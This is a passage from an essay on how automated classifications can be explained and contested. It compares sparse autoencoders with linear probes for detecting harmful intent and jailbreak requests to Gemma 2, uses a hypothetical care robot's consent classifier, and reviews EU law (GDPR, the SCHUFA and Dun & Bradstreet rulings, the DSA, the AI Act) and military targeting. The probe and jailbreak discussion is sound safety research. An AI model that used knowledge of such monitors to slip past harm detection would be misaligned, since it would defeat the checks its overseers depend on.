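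Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would explain labels more readably than probes, whose scores don't give reasons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a few active features, chosen from a very large set. If each feature stood for one recognisable idea, a reviewer could explain a label by listing the features behind it.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2, one of Google's open models. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 new ones from different collections. The test included jailbreaks (wordings designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests) that were not in the training set. It also included requests that looked dangerous but were harmless, because the user only wanted the text in capital letters or a list of synonyms.

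- Ordinary linear probes, which use all the activations, were almost perfect, even on the new examples.
- A single feature from a sparse autoencoder could not even fit the training data.
- About 20 features together fitted it, but did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the new examples.
- Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Linear probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, so the autoencoder was probably discarding information about harm. DeepMind's team therefore made this kind of research a lower priority. Zhang and Ashley's five features had done nearly as well as the full activations, but their short passages were a much easier test than unfamiliar jailbreaks.

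The autoencoders' one use was to reveal that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. Smith and colleagues removed these differences before comparing the methods, because a probe could otherwise have scored well by detecting brackets. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods can spot such problems too.

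Smith and colleagues suggest two explanations for their result. The model may have a concept of harmful intent that the autoencoder failed to find, or it may have no single concept, in which case the probe succeeds by combining many. The second explanation would fit the argument that the philosophers Jackson, Pettit and Smith made against McDowell, that words like "cruel" must follow some pattern even if nobody can state it. The probe's success on unfamiliar requests is evidence of a pattern in what people call harmful intent, but nobody has yet reduced that pattern to a short list of reasons.

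Probes need little enough compute to run continuously, which makes them useful as an alarm. If a distress probe on the care robot's network fires while the label is "consent: yes", a nurse should check. But to build the probe, the home would need recordings that people had already labelled for distress, and the probe would reflect whatever standard they used.

### Does the judgement only move down?

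A sceptic could accept all of this and say that none of the methods has opened the classification step. The component still has to classify the woman as awake, and someone or something has to decide that she "turned her face away" before a precedent applies to her. Whoever designs a test decides which changes ought to matter, and a probe learns from people's labels. Each method replaces one unexplained judgement with several smaller ones, as one would expect from Kant's regress.

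That objection is correct, but it would be decisive only if the smaller judgements were as hard to check as the large one, and many are easier. A nurse can see whether a patient is awake, and two nurses will rarely disagree about it. The robot's log shows whether it announced the wash, and the patient's file shows whether she needs a hearing aid, though it is harder to check whether she understood the announcement. The law students also agreed more on factors than on outcomes in human rights cases, which provides some further support.

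The finding "Withdrawn: no" still contains nearly all of the nurses' original disagreement about the rigid arm. The split has let the son and the inspector see where the dispute lies, though it has not resolved it. It has also removed the complaints about sleeping or uninformed patients, which the home can settle by checking facts.

The reply also assumes that the label follows from the findings and that the findings mean what their names suggest. Leakage breaks the first assumption and a reasoning shortcut breaks the second. If either fails, the split is worse than a bare label, because the son may spend weeks proving that his mother was not informed and still not change the label. The inspector can test the first assumption by switching "informed" from yes to no in a few hundred records and counting how many labels change, and the second by comparing each finding separately with what nurses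 saw.

A list of findings can also be correct and still leave out what matters, as in the case of the daughter's threat. An experienced nurse might sense that something is wrong without being able to name it, and a system that used only its three findings could not do anything similar. This is a good reason to keep the bypass, as long as the record shows when it changed the label.

Nobody will be able to give a further reason for some judgements, such as whether a patient who goes rigid but does nothing else has withdrawn consent. A panel can rule on such a case, giving its reasons and the date, and the family can ask it to reconsider. Until the panel rules, the component has to label that patient without a precedent. The home can count the washes where this happens and have the robot let go, if it safely can, and call a nurse each time.

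## What the law entitles people to learn about a classification

A care home might voluntarily set up a review panel and explain its labels. If it doesn't, the son can demand only what the law entitles him or his mother to. In the EU, data protection law, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act each give some people a right to reasons for some decisions. The rule is usually easy to obtain, but it is harder to find out why a situation fell under it. These laws differ in how much of that explanation they cover.

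### The score as the decision

Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects them significantly. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

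The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in the SCHUFA case, *Case C‑634/21* (2023), according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but would not disclose which elements went into the score or how it weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

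SCHUFA computed the score s(x), and the lender compared it with the threshold t. If only the lender had counted as making a decision, it would have owed OQ an explanation, but it generally did not know how the score had been produced. SCHUFA, which did know, would not have owed her one. OQ could have learned the rule, that the lender turns down applicants with low scores, but not why her score was low.

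The CJEU avoided this result by considering what lenders do with the scores. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The CJEU held that when a score plays such a determining role, producing it is itself a decision under Article 22. SCHUFA therefore needs one of the three legal grounds and owes OQ the safeguards that come with it. The German court doubted that SCHUFA had such a ground, because the statute it might rely on regulates how scores are used, not how they are produced.

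By the same reasoning, a company that runs a consent classifier for care homes may be making the decision itself, since the label determines the verdict. But the care home could argue that Article 22 does not apply because five more minutes of washing does not significantly affect a patient. Article 22 also does not apply if a nurse genuinely decides and the label is only one thing she considers.

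The GDPR is stricter about health data. A decision based solely on automated processing may use such data only with the person's explicit consent, or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. A robot that checks a patient's medical file to work out whether she consents to touch may therefore need her explicit consent to use the file, and a patient with advanced dementia may be unable to give it.

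### Ten euros a month

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns how much a person can find out about an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her insufficiently creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent her indicated very good credit standing, which contradicted the rating.

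An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had broken the law by explaining too little. But the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, thought the agency had already done enough, and CK had to sue again. The second court appointed an expert, who concluded that CK needed at least:

- the personal data the agency had used
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value she had received for each factor
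- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted her to have a list of the scores the agency had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the explanation against other cases.

The CJEU held instead that CK is entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The company must provide an explanation even if its system is complex. The CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is the kind of explanation Zerilli and colleagues recommend.

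Suppose a score is the average of three values and the operator requires at least 50. A woman gets 60 for her age, 30 for her address and 30 for how long she has lived there, so her score is 40. The agency could tell her that an address worth 60 would have raised her score to 50. She could then check whether the agency has the right address, but she wouldn't learn why her address is worth only 30, which may be what she considers unfair.

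The words "actually applied" matter for learned components because a company can easily construct a plausible reason afterwards. Under the CJEU's standard, a reason such as the five centimetres would have to be true of the model that ran on the morning of the wash. American courts hold government agencies to a similar standard. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) cites a 2020 Supreme Court ruling that lets an agency elaborate on the reasons it gave at the time but not provide new ones.

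Trade secrets can limit the right to an explanation but do not remove it. Austrian law generally excluded access where it would compromise a business secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this. A company that thinks the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. CK might therefore get a short explanation while a judge sees the formula, and she would have to rely on the judge to notice if the two did not match.

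### Statements of reasons for removed posts

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers classification more explicitly. When a hosting service restricts a user's content or account, Article 17 requires it to send the user a statement of reasons. According to Brandes's summary, the statement must include the facts and circumstances the service relied on, the legal or contractual ground, why the content falls under that ground, and whether the service used automated means. It must also explain how to seek redress. A complete statement would therefore explain the classification as well as identify the rule.

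Online platforms must also send their statements, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. *Automated Transparency* (2024) calls the database revolutionary because earlier transparency reports gave totals for periods of six months or more and revealed little about individual decisions. But the statements have been vague.

Brandes drew one statement from each of 25 platforms. Eighteen of the statements had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule, or 24 on a stricter reading. Even if the platforms were a random sample, 18 out of 25 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about half to nearly nine-tenths. A language model coded the statements, and only Brandes checked the coding.

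Larger studies have similar findings. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) cites one in which nearly half of the platforms analysed supplied nothing meaningful beyond the mandatory category. It also cites an estimate from *Automated Transparency* that over 99.8% of statements rely on the platform's own terms and not on a law.

Ranucci and colleagues suspect that the design of the database is partly to blame. A platform must choose one of 17 categories for each decision. Fourteen name a type of harm or illegal content, such as violence or animal welfare, and the rest are catch-alls. Any breach of a platform's rules fits the catch-all "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", so a platform is never wrong to choose it for one. The form even lists nudity as an optional subtype of this category.

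Ranucci and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 sort the terms of 31 large services into the categories. The catch-all category received 1,330 of the 6,225 assignments, or about 21%. But a human reader confirmed fewer than a third of the model's assignments in a test sample, so the overlap in the form itself is better evidence.

The database may understate how much platforms tell their own users. It omits the content for privacy reasons, and Brandes found that its form has no field for how to challenge a decision, which the statement sent to the user must include. Some users may therefore receive specific reasons that the public never sees. But a platform that had written such a reason could often enter it in the database too, and few in Brandes's sample did.

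### A cancer post removed as nudity

In October 2020, a user in Brazil posted a picture on Instagram to raise awareness of breast cancer. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five showing uncovered nipples. An automated system removed the post under Facebook's rule on adult nudity, which also applied on Instagram. The rule made an exception for breast cancer awareness, and a heading in Portuguese made the picture's purpose clear. A specific reason for the removal would have helped the user.

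Facebook restored the post after the Oversight Board, an independent body it had set up to review such decisions, selected the case. The company argued that there was nothing left to decide, but the Board ruled anyway, in January 2021. It found that the system had correctly detected the nipples but failed to recognise the words "breast cancer" in the Portuguese text on the image, and so classified the post as prohibited nudity.

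If Facebook had told the user that its system found no sign of a medical purpose, the user could have pointed to the heading. Citing only the rule on nudity would not have helped, because the user could see that the picture showed nipples. The Board recommended that Facebook tell users when automation had removed their content, let them appeal to a person, and regularly audit a representative sample of automated removals.

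In the EU, users can now take such a dispute further under the DSA. Platforms must handle complaints about their decisions free of charge and may not leave them entirely to automated systems. Users can also go to a certified dispute settlement body outside the company, although its decisions do not bind the platform.

### Logs and explanations under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate provisions on records and explanations. High-risk AI systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system. The article sets minimum contents for the logs only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those systems must record when someone used them, which database they searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified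 the result.

For other high-risk systems, Article 12 does not list what to record about a single decision. A log containing only "consent: yes" and the time might be enough, although an auditor would also want the score, the threshold and the version of the definition. Providers must keep the logs for at least six months unless another law sets a different period, according to the text reproduced in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The firm's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. A relative who complains after seven months may find that the logs have been deleted, and Article 12 gives relatives no access to them in any case.

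Under *Article 86* of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a person has the right to a clear explanation from the deployer of the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as employment, education and policing. It must also affect the person significantly and, in their view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so a deployer could still owe an explanation when an official approves every recommendation by hand.

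It is unclear whether the "main elements" in Article 86 include the reason for the label. An employer could answer that its system rated an applicant unsuitable and that it rejects unsuitable applicants, without explaining why the system gave that rating. Courts might interpret Article 86 as generously as the CJEU interpreted the GDPR, but the article applies only where no other EU law already provides the right. A commentary published by AlgoSoc argues that it may have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR.

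The woman at the basin might have no right under Article 86 to learn why the robot classified her as willing, because that right depends on how the law classifies the robot. Annex III includes emotion recognition systems, which the Act defines as systems that infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data. A robot that judges a patient's willingness from her face and voice might be one of them. If it relies on the pressure against its own arm, it might count only as machinery or a medical device, which Article 86 doesn't cover.

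The dates of application add to the uncertainty. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems.

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Logging for high-risk systems listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Logging for high-risk systems in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026, at least on paper |

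The rules mostly do not apply to systems that were on the market before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

The regulation did not postpone Article 86, so the Act's general starting date still applies to it. A consumer manual from the Austrian social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gave the same date before the postponement. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the postponed sections include the rules on which systems count as high-risk. A company could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, and that nobody has the Article 86 right before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

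### When the label is "combatant"

None of these rights helps a person whom an army has classified as a combatant. The AI Act exempts systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes, and the GDPR does not cover national security. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, but it gives the person no right to learn of the label or challenge it. Armies have good reason to keep the label secret before an attack, since a fighter who knew he was on a list would hide. That reason is weaker afterwards, when a family wants to know why someone died.

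States do most of the checking internally. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires them to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. They do not have to publish these reviews. A reviewer could test how often a targeting program labels civilians as combatants, but the review covers the weapon in general and takes place before anyone knows whom the program will label.

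After an attack, the military or a prosecutor may investigate. In September 2009, a German colonel in Afghanistan ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers the Taliban had seized near Kunduz, after an informant said only insurgents were there. The strike also killed civilians, including two young sons of Abdul Hanan. German federal prosecutors closed their criminal investigation because they concluded that the colonel had believed no civilians were present. Hanan took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in *Hanan v. Germany* (2021) that Germany had a duty to investigate the deaths effectively and had done so.

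Hanan therefore obtained an independent review of the investigation, which the families in Minab have not had, since the Pentagon has not released its findings on the strike there. But the outcome of the investigation depended on what the colonel believed. It could end without a charge even if investigators found that the label had been wrong, because he had relied on it honestly.

### How far a person can dispute the label

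| Law | Does it cover the reason for the label? | Can the person have the label reconsidered? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes, if the decision is solely automated or the score largely determines it | Yes, by a person at the company, then by a regulator or court |
| DSA | Yes, but public statements often omit it | Yes, by the platform, then by an outside body that cannot bind it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Unclear | Article 86 itself gives no such right |
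| Law of war | No | No procedure open to the person |

The DSA is the only one of these that expressly requires an explanation of why the case falls under the rule. But almost all the statements rely on the platforms' own rules. A user who shows that the system missed the words "breast cancer" therefore has a stronger complaint than one who thinks the platform defines nudity too broadly, because the platform chose the definition.

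What people can learn about a classification also depends on the evidence that remains after the decision. Anyone can still look at the cancer picture and judge whether the label was right. OQ could correct wrong data about herself and, after the CJEU's ruling, challenge how SCHUFA had scored her. But her label was a prediction that she might not repay, and because the lender refused the loan, nobody could find out whether she would have.
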